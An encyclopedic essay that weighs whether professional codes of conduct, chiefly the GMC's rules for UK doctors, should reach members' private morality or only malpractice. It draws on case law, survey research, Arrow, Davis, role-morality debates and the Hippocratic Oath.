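# Should professional codes of conduct cover personal morality or only professional malpractice?

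## Professional codes and how they are enforced

Medicine, law and many other professions have a professional code, a written set of standards that the profession or its regulator applies to everyone who practises. People have long disagreed about how much of a member's life such a code should cover. Hardly anyone objects to punishing a surgeon under the code for operating drunk. The case is harder when a surgeon does good work but commits adultery, or does good work but posts insulting political opinions online at weekends. Two people who agree that the code should punish these surgeons may still disagree about why.

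The encyclopedia article *Nature and Role of Codes and other Ethics Directives* counts an occupation as a profession when it provides a service to clients and society and rests on specialised knowledge that takes long training to acquire. Professions also claim the right to regulate themselves. A code is part of a bargain in which the profession promises certain standards and society grants it power and autonomy.

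Malpractice is incompetent, negligent or dishonest work in a professional role, whether or not it leads to a lawsuit. Professional misconduct is a regulator's term for a serious breach of its standards, and in English law it can include conduct outside work. Censure is a formal statement by peers or a regulator that a member acted wrongly, and it does not necessarily remove the member's right to practise.

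Codes also contain statements that nobody enforces. Dickens, in *Codes of Conduct and Ethics Guidelines*, separates the floor, a minimum below which a member commits misconduct, from the ceiling, an aspiration that most members will not reach. The Australian Nursing Council put the two in separate documents. Members do not risk their careers by falling short of an aspiration to be compassionate or upright, so the dispute over private morality is mostly about the floor.

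### Crimes, contracts and oaths

A surgeon may have to answer to several bodies for the same act, and only one of them is applying a professional code.

Criminal courts punish offenders and require proof beyond reasonable doubt. The General Medical Council (GMC), which registers doctors in the United Kingdom, describes its purpose as protecting the public. The GMC's *Our regulatory role in cases concerning public confidence* explains that the regulator asks only whether an allegation is more likely true than not, so it can pursue a doctor after the police have dropped the case. The GMC takes no action over some offences, such as speeding, but the law requires it to send a case to a tribunal if the doctor has received a prison sentence, even a suspended one.

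An employer's rules come from a contract of employment and bind only its staff. The National's *British-Jordanian doctor sues NHS after ‘suspension mid-shift for posts criticising Israel’* (2026) reports that Nadeem Crowe is suing a National Health Service (NHS) trust that he alleges suspended him mid-shift over posts on a private account. A trust can suspend a doctor even when the regulator would take no action. Employers' procedures can also define professional conduct narrowly. The law firm Browne Jacobson summarises a Court of Appeal ruling about a surgeon whose alleged faults included rudeness and refusing management's instructions. The court held that, under the NHS disciplinary procedure in that case, professional conduct means conduct that arises from the exercise of medical skills, not all conduct at work.

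An oath is a personal vow that people swear when they enter a profession, as some doctors have sworn the Hippocratic Oath. A code is a collective statement that binds members even if they never swore an oath.

These systems can also lead to different decisions about the same person, as Mrs Justice Collins Rice's High Court judgment in *GMC v Bramhall* shows. Simon Bramhall, a transplant surgeon in Birmingham, had burned his initials onto the livers of two patients. He pleaded guilty in a criminal court in December 2017, and three years later a medical tribunal suspended him for five months. The GMC appealed, arguing that the suspension was too short to maintain public confidence in doctors or proper standards among them.

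### Three grounds for punishing a member

A code can claim authority over conduct because the conduct shows bad or dishonest work, because it damages public trust in the profession as a whole, or because it is morally wrong. Operating on a patient while drunk meets all three criteria. Adultery that remains a private matter has nothing to do with work, but an affair can become relevant to it. In *General Medical Council v Stone* (National Archives), a doctor had an affair with a patient and produced letters that the recipients would not have accepted as valid if they had known of the relationship. The tribunal found the letters dishonest even though their contents were true, because the relationship undermined his independence. A critic who considers adultery a private matter could fully accept that finding.

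Parliament has given the General Medical Council (GMC) no power to punish immorality as such. The Medical Act 1983, quoted in *Sastry and Okpara v GMC* (Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, 2022), gives the GMC three objectives: to protect the health, safety and well-being of the public, to maintain public confidence in the profession, and to maintain proper professional standards and conduct. The GMC can still act on immoral conduct if it damages public confidence in the profession.

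A regulator with a duty to maintain public confidence in doctors can have a reason to act against an adulterous surgeon even if it has no view about adultery. If enough people think adultery disgraceful in a doctor, the surgeon's conduct lowers their confidence. The regulator's reason to act then rests on the public's moral opinion, which the regulator never has to assert or defend. If the public later stops minding, the regulator no longer has that reason to act on the same conduct.

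English law allows doctors to be disciplined for conduct outside their medical practice. In a 1999 appeal by a doctor who ran a hospital, Lord Clyde said that misconduct must be serious and linked to the profession of medicine, but that conduct removed from practice might qualify if it was immoral, outrageous or disgraceful enough, because it could harm the profession's reputation. A tribunal panel reasoned the same way when it struck off a doctor who had abducted her six-year-old daughter and taken her to Pakistan, a case that BMJ's *Fitness to Practise Revisited* (2013) found strange. The panel accepted that her conduct did not relate to her medical practice, but its chairman explained that misconduct could include conduct "of a morally culpable or otherwise disgraceful kind" that might prejudice the profession's reputation. The only limit in the panel's test is how strongly people disapprove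 of the conduct, which is easy to miss here because almost everyone considers child abduction a grave wrong.

The GMC's *Public Confidence Thresholds Research* (2026) provides some direct evidence of what people mean when they say that a doctor's private conduct shakes their confidence. Researchers working for the GMC put eight invented cases to 2,018 members of the public and ran twelve discussion groups. In one case, which closely resembles that of the third surgeon, someone identifiable as a doctor uses offensive but lawful language online about the conflict in the Middle East. About 70% of respondents rated this a moderate or high concern for confidence in the profession, but they agreed much less about what to do. A warning was the most popular choice, at 44%, while 12% wanted no action and 7% wanted the doctor struck off. Some respondents worried that the doctor might treat certain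 patients unfairly, which is a concern about the doctor's work, while others objected to the offence caused.

Participants' personal values mattered a great deal in the discussion groups, and some held that any dishonesty is morally wrong and calls a person's whole character into question. *Public confidence*, the GMC's own summary of the research, acknowledges that the reasons people gave sometimes reflected their "core values" more than the circumstances of the case. It also says that the GMC sets its thresholds where it finds the greatest consensus, and that public expectations change over time. So a regulator that means to protect only the profession's standing may end up enforcing whatever most people currently think is decent.

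The survey found that 85% of respondents thought it important that doctors' behaviour outside work be in keeping with professional standards, but this is a much weaker view than wanting a regulator to punish behaviour that is not. The researchers chose cases on which they expected people to differ, and they noticed that some respondents confused confidence in the profession with their own feelings about seeing the doctor in question. Surveys of this kind also don't measure whether anyone would actually stay away from a hospital, which is the harm the GMC gives as its reason for protecting confidence. In an earlier consultation, 94% of respondents opposed action over conduct outside medical practice, according to a GMC document quoted by the blog Wishful Thinking in Medical Education (2012). The GMC disagreed and proposed a duty to justify public trust "at all times". The current code, in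 the GMC's *Domain 4*, lacks those three words but keeps the duty, and describes good doctors as upholding high personal and professional standards.

The GMC limits the appeal to public confidence. It asks whether the confidence of a fully informed and reasonable member of the public is realistically likely to be damaged. In some cases it also points to a risk at work, suggesting that a doctor who is violent at home may handle the safeguarding of patients badly. Courts can insist on evidence for such a link. In October 2026 the High Court lifted interim restrictions on a transplant surgeon under GMC investigation over alleged sexual violence and abuse in private relationships, as Fitness to Practise News' *High Court overturns GMC interim restrictions on doctor over private relationship allegations* (2026) reports. The surgeon denied the allegations and the police had taken no further action,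 but a tribunal had barred the surgeon from seeing female patients face to face except in life-threatening emergencies. The judge held that serious private allegations did not by themselves show that restrictions on clinical work were necessary, and also faulted the tribunal's public-interest reasoning. The ruling left the GMC free to continue investigating and did not settle whether the allegations were true.

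### Sanctions and who controls them

From lightest to heaviest, the usual order is this.

| Sanction | Who controls it | What the member loses |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of reputation | No single body: colleagues, clients, the press | Esteem, referrals, sometimes a job |
| Private warning | A committee of the society or regulator | Little, unless the conduct recurs |
| Published censure | A committee of the society or regulator | A clean public record |
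| Expulsion from a society | The society, under its agreement with members | Membership and whatever work depends on it |
| Loss of licence | A regulator with powers from the state | The legal right to do the work |

The order is only rough. Nobody holds a hearing before a reputation collapses, and the collapse can cost more than a formal suspension.

A weakness of handling complaints privately is that outsiders cannot tell whether anything happened. *Nature and Role of Codes and other Ethics Directives* describes a 1992 guide under which the American Academy of Orthopaedic Surgeons investigated surgeons' allegations against one another confidentially. Complaints from patients fell outside its remit, so it forwarded them to the surgeon with a letter urging him or her to contact the patient. The GMC's formal warnings, by contrast, go on the public record. Some members of the GMC's discussion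 groups asked, unprompted, for a milder sanction for a drunken fight between friends or an offensive post.

A medical tribunal first decides which facts the GMC has proved, then whether they impair the doctor's fitness to practise (whether the doctor is safe and trustworthy enough to do the work), and only then what sanction to impose. The sanctions more serious than a warning are conditions on the doctor's practice, suspension, and removal from the register. Conditions are better suited to poor technique, since a hospital can supervise a surgeon's operations, but the GMC admits that it is difficult to devise a workplace restriction that addresses behaviour outside work. A tribunal may therefore have few options between a warning and suspension when the conduct is purely private.

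English judges have tended to let the profession decide how much its reputation requires. In *Dad v The General Dental Council* (2000), Lord Hope called the members of a professional committee the "best qualified" to judge, and said that a court would be very slow to interfere with the penalty they chose.

Expulsion from a voluntary society rests on a different power from loss of a licence, because the society has only the authority that its members gave it by joining. No statute regulates psychotherapists in the United Kingdom, and the leading professional body, the United Kingdom Council for Psychotherapy, is a charity with about 9,000 members. Peter Aston paid it £286 a year and agreed to follow its code. In August 2025 he told the clinic where he worked that he was in a relationship with a woman whose therapy with him had ended the month before. The clinic dismissed him that day, before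 anyone had complained to the council, as Mr Justice Cotter recounts in the High Court's *Peter Aston v United Kingdom Council for Psychotherapy* (2025). The council's panel suspended him from its register in September, and on review noted that he could still earn a living as a coach. The council could take away only the benefits of membership, though these may be considerable where clinics and clients insist on it.

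The GMC's power comes from an Act of Parliament, and a surgeon who dislikes its code cannot resign and carry on operating. The tribunal that removed the colorectal surgeon Mohammad Adil from the medical register in September 2023 was using a statutory power, as the High Court judge noted on appeal (2024). Courts supervise both licensing bodies and professional societies. In Aston's case the judge observed that a society exercising a discretion under a contract must meet the same standards of rationality and fairness as a public authority. But even when the procedure is fair, a licensing body that adopts a contested moral rule can end a dissenting practitioner's career, whereas a society with the same rule can only end their membership.

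### The narrow and the broad position

A narrow code covers only conduct that counts against a member's professional merit, meaning the skill, care and honesty that make someone good at the profession's work. It covers a surgeon who operates drunk, but covers adultery or online posts only if they affect the member's work. People who favour a narrow code generally want peers to enforce it through reputation and censure.

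A broad code also governs private character, opinions or contested moral questions, and could apply to all three surgeons. Its supporters hold that people remain members of their profession outside work. *A higher standard*, an article from the British medical defence organisation MDDUS, says that doctors "at all times wear the mantle of the profession".

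## The argument for limiting codes to professional malpractice

The case for a narrow code rests on four premises:

1. A profession has authority over its members because of what they know, and that knowledge does not make them experts on morality at large.
2. Members disagree about morality, so a code that binds all of them needs grounds they share as practitioners.
3. Losing a livelihood is a heavy penalty, and whoever imposes it needs a ground of matching weight.
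4. Practitioners can judge work that clients cannot, so censure informs the public, but only while it tracks the quality of the work.

Someone can favour a narrow code without accepting all four premises. For example, they could think doctors are excellent judges of morality and still object to ending a surgeon's career over an affair. The premises about expertise and disagreement concern what a code may contain, the premise about livelihoods concerns the penalty, and the premise about clients explains why peers should judge one another at all.

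### Expertise and disagreement

A panel of surgeons can tell whether a colleague should have clamped an artery sooner, but surgical training doesn't make them better judges of adultery. Luegenbiehl and Davis (1992), in *Engineering Codes of Ethics*, raise the same worry about engineering, asking whether the experts in morals are philosophers or clergy rather than engineers. They answer that a code is a guide to what engineers may reasonably expect of one another as engineers, which takes no special insight into morals, but this answer works only for codes about engineering.

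The expertise premise fits a statutory regulator less well, because Parliament could tell the GMC to police doctors' marriages even if nobody believed that doctors were wise about marriage. A defender of the narrow code can ask why Parliament would give that job to a medical regulator rather than an ordinary court. The English courts' reason for deferring to professional committees also does not apply when the question is how wicked an affair is.

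There is good evidence that moral disagreement limits what a code can contain. The bioethicist Robert Veatch (1995) compared how health organisations have handled abortion in *Medical Codes and Oaths*. The 1975 directives for Catholic health facilities in the United States devoted seven of their 43 principles to the subject and forbade any directly intended termination before viability. Organisations with a more mixed membership wrote much less. The World Medical Association's Declaration of Geneva asked doctors to respect human life "from the time of conception", and a 1983 revision softened this to "from its beginning". The American Nurses' Association avoided direct comment. An organisation with one code for Catholics and non-Catholics has to find words that both can accept, or leave the subject out. If it takes a side, some members will face the conflict Veatch describes for a Catholic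 nurse who belongs to two groups with opposed rules.

The disagreement premise proves less than it may seem to. Practitioners also disagree about purely professional matters. One early American engineering code forbade engineers to accept any payment beyond their stated charges to the client, while another allowed payments from suppliers if the client consented. Engineers can at least argue about such a rule by asking which version makes for better engineering. A more serious problem is that some private wrongs are not contested. Almost every doctor would condemn the colleague who abducted her own daughter, so moral disagreement is no reason to leave child abduction out of a medical code. The premise counts against codes that take sides on abortion or politics, but a defender of the narrow code needs a different argument to protect the abductor's licence.

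### Losing a livelihood

In *Uncertainty and Medical Care* (1963), the economist Kenneth Arrow distinguished three ways a state can treat an occupation. It can license the occupation and exclude everyone unqualified, certify the qualified and let others work without a certificate, or do nothing and leave consumers to choose. Someone who loses a certificate can keep working, though with fewer clients, so the livelihood premise has more force against licensing bodies than against voluntary societies.

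People have little choice about accepting a profession's code when a single body controls entry to the work. A surgeon, for example, trains for well over a decade and can't take the skill to another occupation. The body may also change its terms after the surgeon has joined. This weakens the argument, made by supporters of a broad code, that nobody has to become a doctor and that people who accept the profession's income and esteem also accept its standards.

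Regulators also reply that striking a doctor off protects the public and is not meant as a punishment. This seems to support limiting codes to malpractice, because a protective measure is justified only if there is a danger, and a surgeon who operates well but commits adultery is not a danger to patients. The regulator would have to appeal to public confidence in the profession instead.

The livelihood premise gives no reason to oppose light penalties. A private warning does a doctor little harm, so a minor reason may be enough to justify it. Someone could therefore accept the premise and still favour a broad code enforced only by warnings and censure.

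### What a client can learn from a censure

Even a broad code with light penalties may have a drawback, because clients use censure as information. Arrow observed that in medicine the customer cannot test the product before consuming it. Someone with a severe illness has few chances to learn from experience, and the doctor knows far more than the patient about what a treatment is likely to do. Teaching notes on Arrow's essay from the University of South Carolina add that a patient who could evaluate a doctor's advice would already know it and would not need to buy it. Patients therefore rely on a general belief in the doctor's ability and good faith. Arrow used this to explain both the entry requirements and the ethical restraints on doctors, such as the expectation that their advice about further treatment has nothing to do with their income. In *Information and Economic Behavior*, he later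 listed the development of ethical codes among the non-market activities that keep some markets going.

A licence shows that a doctor once trained properly but, as Arrow acknowledged in a footnote, it does not guarantee good work thirty years later. Censure by colleagues can partly make up for this if clients can tell what the censure means.

Suppose that 5% of a country's surgeons do bad work, and that a committee publishes a list of 100 surgeons it has censured. If it censured them all for bad work and got its facts right, patients can be sure that every surgeon on the list has done bad work. But suppose it censured only 40 for bad work and the other 60 for their opinions, and that surgeons with those opinions are no better or worse at surgery than others. About three of the 60 will also do bad work, so the list will contain about 43 bad surgeons, and a patient should conclude that a surgeon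 on it is probably fine.

| | All 100 censured for bad work | 40 censured for bad work, 60 for opinions |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a surgeon on the list does bad work | 100% | about 43% |
| Chance that a surgeon not on the list does bad work | 4.0% | 4.6% |

The bottom row hardly changes, because most bad surgeons escape censure either way.

The committee could print a reason beside each name, and patients could then ignore the 60. This would solve much of the problem if the committee wrote the reasons plainly and patients read them. But a phrase like "conduct bringing the profession into disrepute" could refer to a concealed surgical error or a rude post. Printing reasons also wouldn't give the committee more time. If it can hear only 100 cases a year, 60 surgeons it could have censured for bad work keep a clean record.

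A supporter of a broad code may argue that private conduct is related to work. But the link would have to be very strong to make the list much more reliable. If the 60 were three times as likely as other surgeons to do bad work, the chance that a surgeon on the list does bad work would rise only from 43% to 49%. It would reach 70% only if half of the 60 were bad surgeons, which is ten times the ordinary rate. Whether any kind of private conduct predicts misconduct at work that well is an empirical question.

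Clients also need peers to judge because the public pays little attention to purely professional faults. The French sociologist Émile Durkheim, in *Professional Ethics and Civic Morals*, gave the example of a bookkeeper who is lax about accounting rules. The bookkeeper's organisation treats this as an offence, but outsiders do not see the bookkeeper as guilty. Durkheim argued that most people have no clear sense of what a profession's work requires because only some people do it. Outsiders react strongly only when the fault also offends common morality or is serious enough to have wide repercussions. He concluded that a professional group has to make and enforce these rules itself.

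This suggests that professions should police malpractice and leave personal morality to the public. Neighbours, newspapers and relatives can recognise adultery or an insulting post without help, and they already punish both through loss of reputation, but they can't recognise a careless suture. A professional committee that spends its effort on adultery duplicates their penalty and neglects the malpractice that only it can punish. Durkheim did not draw this conclusion himself. He also thought that the more closely members of a group associate, the more rules they make and the more authority those rules have. If he was right, close-knit professions will tend to write broad codes whether or not they have good reason to.

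Supporters of a broad code can also draw on Arrow's theory. He thought that doctors avoid looking like profit-maximisers in order to signal that they will act for the patient, and that sending such signals can involve behaviour that efficiency does not strictly require. A respectable private life might be a signal of the same kind. But a doctor who avoids looking greedy reassures patients about a conflict of interest in the consulting room, since the doctor who recommends an operation may also be paid for it. Marital fidelity has no such direct connection with the doctor's advice, so it could work as a signal only if faithful spouses gave better advice.

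Economists have doubted whether professional ethics serves clients at all. *The Market for Medical Ethics* (Bloche, 2001) reports that health economists commonly find Arrow's claim naive or outdated, and treat professional norms as monopolistic constraints. Some past rules did protect members' incomes. A narrow code avoids part of this problem, because it wouldn't punish a doctor for truthfully advertising low prices, which shows no lack of skill, care or honesty. But a narrow code can't make peers discipline each other, and they may be unwilling to do so. An article in the magazine Proto (2013) notes that patients rely on doctors to police doctors, "but they tend to stick together". The client premise therefore supports a narrow code only where peers report and punish bad work.

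### Codes as conventions among practitioners

The philosopher John Ladd objected to all codes of ethics, whether broad or narrow. In *The Quest for a Code of Professional Ethics* (1980), he argued that ethics is open-ended, critical reflection, so an association cannot settle an ethical question by adopting a rule about it. In his view, an association that attaches penalties to its principles has made something like law and mislabelled it as ethics. A post on a BMJ blog similarly argues that inferring that an act is right because a code permits it is an appeal to authority. The philosopher Dallas Willard, in *How to Make 'Professional Ethics' Ethics*, thought that professional groups easily develop elaborate norms that serve only to defend members against charges of wrongdoing.

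Someone who favours a narrow code can concede most of this. A rule against operating drunk can state a condition for doing surgery, much as traffic law states which side of the road to drive on, without settling any moral question. Surgeons remain free to reflect on whether the rule is a good one. The concession is harder for someone who wants a code to condemn adultery because adultery is wrong, since that rule's only basis is the moral verdict. Ladd's objection, which he aimed at all codes, is therefore strongest against broad ones.

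Michael Davis, a philosopher who has written extensively on engineering ethics, offers a more constructive account of why a practitioner should obey a code. Luegenbiehl and Davis describe a code as a "contract between professionals", a convention that lets people who share an ideal of service pursue it together. They explain the idea through the case of Robert Lund, vice-president for engineering at Morton Thiokol, which built the booster rockets for the space shuttle Challenger. In January 1986 Lund's engineers unanimously recommended against a launch the next morning because the temperature would be close to freezing and the rubber rings that sealed the boosters seemed to erode more in the cold. Lund agreed until his boss asked him to think like a manager rather than an engineer. He then approved the launch, a ring failed, and all seven astronauts died.

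Ordinary morality often lets people weigh a small risk to others against the interests of those close to them. Parents who drive a child to school slightly raise the chance of a fatal accident, and nobody blames them. An engineering code can require more by putting public safety above the employer's interests. Without such a rule, Luegenbiehl and Davis argue, an engineer who objected to a dangerous design could object only as a private person, and the employer could replace her with someone who did not object. When engineers generally refuse, each risks less by refusing. Lund had reason to want other engineers to keep to that practice, so he could not justify making an exception for himself.

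Luegenbiehl and Davis base the duty on fairness, because someone who benefits from claiming to be an engineer should do what makes the claim worth something. The duty does not rest on a literal promise, since an engineer might never have joined a society or sworn to anything. It also does not depend much on enforcement. They thought an American engineer who violated a society's code was unlikely to face even formal censure, and that the main penalty was the bad opinion of people who knew about the violation.

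Their test also applies to private life, though they were not writing about it. An honest engineer needs other engineers to be honest, because otherwise employers will hire whoever cuts corners. She doesn't need them to be faithful to their spouses, since infidelity gives them no advantage in getting hired. A supporter of a broad code has one way to pass the test. If a few disgraceful members lower the fees and influence of everyone else, each member benefits when the others behave respectably, and a convention among practitioners could then reach into private life. Its purpose, however, would be to protect the profession's standing rather than to improve anyone's engineering.

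### Whether professional duties form a separate morality

Davis's account allows a professional role to create demands that other people do not face. Philosophers use the term "role morality" for duties or permissions that a person has only because of a professional role. If doctors have a separate morality, the profession might be entitled to decide how far it extends. But if they are bound by the same morality as everyone else, the profession needs a special reason to hold doctors to a stricter standard in their marriages than plumbers.

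The philosophers Benjamin Freedman and Mike Martin debated this in the journal *Ethics*. Freedman held that professional morality is separate from ordinary morality because it can require acts that would be immoral for a non-professional. For example, a doctor may have to keep a patient's secret even when it would be wrong for a friend to keep it. Martin (1981), in *Professional and Ordinary Morality*, accepted that such acts exist and asked why being a professional makes them permissible. Doctors have special skills, use them to perform a particular function, are responsible for a social good, and have society's authorisation to practise. Freedman put most weight on the authorisation, while Martin emphasised the skills, function and responsibility.

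Martin used an extreme case to argue against relying on authorisation. If a society authorised doctors to perform inhumane experiments on Jews to gain medical knowledge, its permission would not justify the experiments. Someone has to use ordinary moral reasoning to judge whether the society's wishes are reasonable. Martin also rejected Freedman's claim that a patient's right to confidentiality comes from a privilege society grants the profession. In his view, the patient's moral right to privacy comes first, and the privilege exists to protect it.

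Martin seems to have the stronger argument here, and his position suits the narrow code. If authorisation were enough, society could also authorise a profession to govern its members' private lives, and nothing in the theory would count against it. If every special duty has to come from a doctor's skills, function or responsibilities, a rule about adultery must be connected to one of them. But "responsibilities" can be read broadly, and a supporter of a broad code could argue that they include keeping the public's trust at all times.

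In medicine, the same dispute has continued between Rosamond Rhodes and defenders of common morality, the view that medical ethics is everyday ethics applied to medical situations. In *Why not common morality?*, Rhodes (2019) gives seven counterexamples. In everyday life, people may look after their own interests, make decisions by tossing a coin, pass on gossip, avoid people of bad character and have sex with any consenting adult. Doctors must act for the good of patients, rely on scientific evidence, keep confidences, treat people without judging them and refuse sex with patients even when the patient proposes it. Doctors must also do two things that everyday manners discourage: ask about bowels and drug use, and check whether a patient is capable of making a decision instead of presuming it.

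Critics doubted that these examples reveal a second morality. *Common morality and medical ethics* argues that common morality already condemns the nurse who sits reading a newspaper in a crowded emergency room, because ordinary people also have a duty to prevent harm when they can do so easily. *Doctors should be morally common* warns that a separate medical ethics would cut doctors' decisions off from the patients medicine exists to serve. Rhodes had anticipated part of the reply, arguing that a promise might turn an optional kindness into a duty but could not turn a forbidden act into a required one. Her argument is less convincing than it looks, because circumstances change what a single principle requires. For example, respect for other people requires your doctor to ask about your bowels, though it requires a stranger on a train not to.

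In *Professional morality is applied morality* (2023), the nurse and ethicist Roger Newham sees a dilemma for anyone who believes in a separate professional morality. If professional duties rest on morality, they are not separately professional, and if they rest only on the nature of the profession, they are not morality.

The two sides differ less about private conduct than their theories suggest. Neither theory gives a medical committee an obvious reason to judge the adulterous surgeon. All seven of Rhodes's examples concern how a professional treats patients or does the work. She notes that doctors who would warn a smoker during an appointment walk past the same person in the street without comment, as anyone else would.

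Trust poses a difficulty for a narrow reading of Rhodes. The first of Rhodes's sixteen duties is to seek trust and deserve it, because society gives doctors dangerous powers that nobody else has. Some regulators extend that reasoning to private life. In its *Code of Professional Conduct 2019* (2019), the Malaysian Medical Council expects a high standard of personal as well as professional conduct because patients let doctors into their most intimate emotions and secrets. But these patients need a doctor who will not repeat the secrets or exploit the intimacy.

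### Who should write the code

Rhodes holds that the profession should define its own duties, because only its members adequately understand the risks and benefits of what they do. Veatch is sceptical of this kind of claim. He argues that a profession might defend its rules in three ways. It might appeal to principles that everyone accepts, invent norms for its own members as a club does, or claim that the rules serve the public in ways only members can see. If everyone accepts the principles, outsiders can help write the rules. If the profession acts as a club or claims private insight, it will eventually conflict with the public over how its members should behave, and it is not clear why the public should defer.

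Veatch gives the example of a British doctor who told the parents of a sixteen-year-old girl that she was taking birth-control pills, believing that telling them would benefit her. The British Medical Association's code at the time let doctors break a confidence for the patient's good, and the General Medical Council acquitted the doctor of unprofessional conduct. In 1971 the association changed its position so that a patient's refusal would prevail, but it later partly reversed this change. Medical knowledge did not settle whether the girl's wishes or the doctor's view of her interests should count for more, and the girl had as much claim to an opinion on that as any doctor.

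This is a problem for narrow codes as well as broad ones, because confidentiality is plainly part of a doctor's work. The best reply is that what a code covers and who writes it are different questions. Patients could help write the rule on confidentiality, and a committee of doctors could then decide whether a colleague broke it and whether there was a medical emergency. But anyone who makes this reply must reduce the expertise premise to a claim about finding facts and judging technique, and give up the idea that expertise entitles a profession to set its own standards.

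### Character at work and at home

Virtue theorists would start with the practitioner rather than the rules. Edmund Pellegrino, an American physician and philosopher, argued that medical ethics depends on the doctor's character, because the doctor has to interpret and apply every rule, often with no witness except a patient who does not understand what is happening. *The Virtues in Medical Practice* (1993), which he wrote with David Thomasma, discusses traits such as fidelity to trust, compassion and practical wisdom. Other virtue theorists add, following Aristotle, that nobody can fully possess one virtue without the others. On that view, a surgeon who deceives a spouse for years has a defect that may well appear in the operating theatre, and a code that ignored the deception would overlook evidence of that defect.

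People may not be consistent between work and private life, and someone can be scrupulous with patients but unfaithful to a spouse. Even if character is indivisible, a committee can observe only acts, and a surgeon's complication rates, records and treatment of colleagues are more direct evidence of how the surgeon behaves at work than the state of a marriage. Patients lose nothing when the committee overlooks bad character that never affects the work, and a narrow code already covers the result when it does, although the committee may have to wait until a patient suffers. That delay is the best reason to consider private conduct that is a strong warning, such as violence.

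A code can also require some virtues without requiring all of them. The Medical Council of Hong Kong's *Code of Professional Conduct* (2022) refers to "role-specific obligations and virtues". Rhodes wants doctors to develop the character to take pleasure in meeting their professional obligations and to restrain desires that would interfere with them. A doctor with that character might still be vain, or unfaithful to a spouse.

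Honesty is the hardest virtue to divide into professional and private parts. A narrow code counts it as part of professional merit because clients have to rely on what practitioners tell them. If a surgeon forges a document to win a private lawsuit, a defender of the narrow code can hardly deny that the forgery bears on merit, but then has difficulty explaining why lying to a spouse is different. The difference may be that people commonly lie about affairs and rarely forge documents, so a client can learn more from the forgery. That is a guess about human behaviour and could be wrong.

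### The moral judgments inside professional merit

The hardest objection to a narrow code is that people may have to answer a moral question before they can agree on what good work is. Such a code is supposed to let a profession avoid contested moral questions by judging its members only on whether they are good at the work.

Rhodes discusses a case from the philosopher Bernard Gert and his colleagues in which an elderly woman with depression has lost a dangerous amount of weight. She understands that she may die and that electroconvulsive treatment would probably cure her depression, and she admits that an irrational fear stops her from consenting. Gert and his colleagues conclude that she lacks the capacity to decide and that doctors should treat her over her objection, and Rhodes agrees that assessing capacity in this way is a doctor's duty. Another doctor might think it wrong to force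 treatment on a woman who understands her situation so well. That doctor and one who would treat her could agree on every medical fact and be equally skilled with the equipment. A committee would have to weigh the woman's freedom against her life to decide which of them is the better doctor.

Almost any contested question can enter a code limited to professional malpractice. Someone who believes that abortion is killing can say that a doctor who performs one shows a lack of care for a patient, and someone who believes that women are entitled to abortion can say the same of a doctor who refuses. Both argue in terms of professional merit, without mentioning private character.

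A defender of the narrow code can respond that merit includes only what practitioners and clients want from the work despite their moral differences. Opponents on abortion can agree that a surgeon should be sober, should not perforate the uterus and should not lie about the risks. The code would leave matters on which they disagree to the law and individual conscience. This response returns to the premise about disagreement and keeps the code short. But on some matters clients need a single rule, even though people disagree about what it should be. The sixteen-year-old needed to know before she saw the doctor whether he would tell her parents, and the narrow code would not have satisfied everyone in her case.

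A narrow code therefore cannot be morally neutral. Its defenders can claim that it covers only the moral questions the work raises, such as what a doctor owes a frightened patient, and not how a doctor should live. That is still a substantial limit, and it protects a surgeon who commits adultery. It offers much less to practitioners who disagree with their profession about the work itself. If the profession calls a lawful procedure good medicine, a doctor who regards that procedure as killing will not accept that the profession has stayed out of morality.

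## The Hippocratic Oath

The Hippocratic Oath is a Greek text of about twenty lines in which a new doctor makes promises about teachers, patients and patients' households. It is named after Hippocrates, a physician from the island of Cos who worked in the late fifth century BC, but nobody knows who wrote it. Scholars have usually dated it to around 400 BC, though some now date parts of it two or three centuries later. Both sides of the dispute over professional codes can quote it. Most of the promises concern the treatment of patients, which supports a code limited to professional conduct, but the doctor also swears to keep his life as well as his art "pure and holy".

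The Oath bound only those who swore it, and historians disagree about how many did. The medical historian Vivian Nutton once suggested that doctors may not have generally sworn it before the sixteenth century. Yulia Ustinova (2024), in *Medical Fraternity*, thinks that more than a tiny minority of doctors in classical Greece swore it. She also points out that Greek states did not license doctors, so a doctor could not lose a licence for breaking the Oath.

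### The promises in order

In the table, "guild" means the body of practitioners who teach and recognise one another.

| Clause | What the doctor says | What it governs |
|---|---|---|
| The gods | Apollo, Asclepius, Hygieia, Panacea and all the other gods are witnesses | The oath itself |
| The teacher | He will treat his teacher as a parent, and teach only his own sons, his teacher's sons and sworn pupils | The guild |
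| Treatment | He will use regimen for the benefit of the sick | Work |
| The deadly drug | He will not give one when asked, or suggest it | Work |
| The pessary | He will not give a woman one that causes abortion | Work |
| Life and art | He will keep both pure and holy | Work and private life |
| The stone | He will leave cutting to those who practise it | Work and the guild |
| Houses | He will enter to help the sick, and avoid wrongdoing and sexual acts there | Work |
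| Secrecy | He will not repeat what people should not speak of | Work, and perhaps private life |
| Reward and curse | May he enjoy his life and art with lasting honour if he keeps the oath, and the opposite if he breaks it | Work and private life |

The opening of the Hippocratic Oath follows a common Greek pattern. In *Healing Heroes*, the linguist Paul Martin (2019) uses a definition in which a person swearing an oath declares something, names superhuman powers as witnesses and invites a curse on himself if he swears falsely. The Greek word for the gods' role can mean either "witness" or "arbiter", and Martin prefers "arbiter" because an arbiter would also decide the punishment. A written contract accompanied the spoken oath, with terms set to suit each pupil's means.

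The pupil's promises to his teacher take up the Oath's longest paragraph. In Martin's translation, the pupil will live his life "communally" with the teacher, while in a version that Horace Howe sent to a journal (*The Oath of Hippocrates*, 1905), he promises to "share my substance". Ustinova thinks the pupil promised only to help a teacher who ran short of money. According to an ancient commentary ascribed to the physician Galen, the Asclepiads, families who claimed descent from the healing god Asclepius, had once taught medicine only to their own children, and Hippocrates feared that the craft would die out. The Oath let them take in outsiders by making each one a kind of relative.

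The oath's restriction on who may be taught medicine fits badly in a code that covers only malpractice. A doctor who teaches medicine to a stranger shows no lack of skill, care or honesty, though the guild could reply that patients are safer when it chooses who learns. Outsiders could also mistake such an oath for a conspiracy. Around 160 BC, the Roman politician Cato warned his son that Greek doctors had sworn among themselves to kill all barbarians with their medicine. Cristian Tolsa (2019), in *On the Origins of the Hippocratic Oath*, suspects that Cato had read an early version containing little more than the promises to the teacher.

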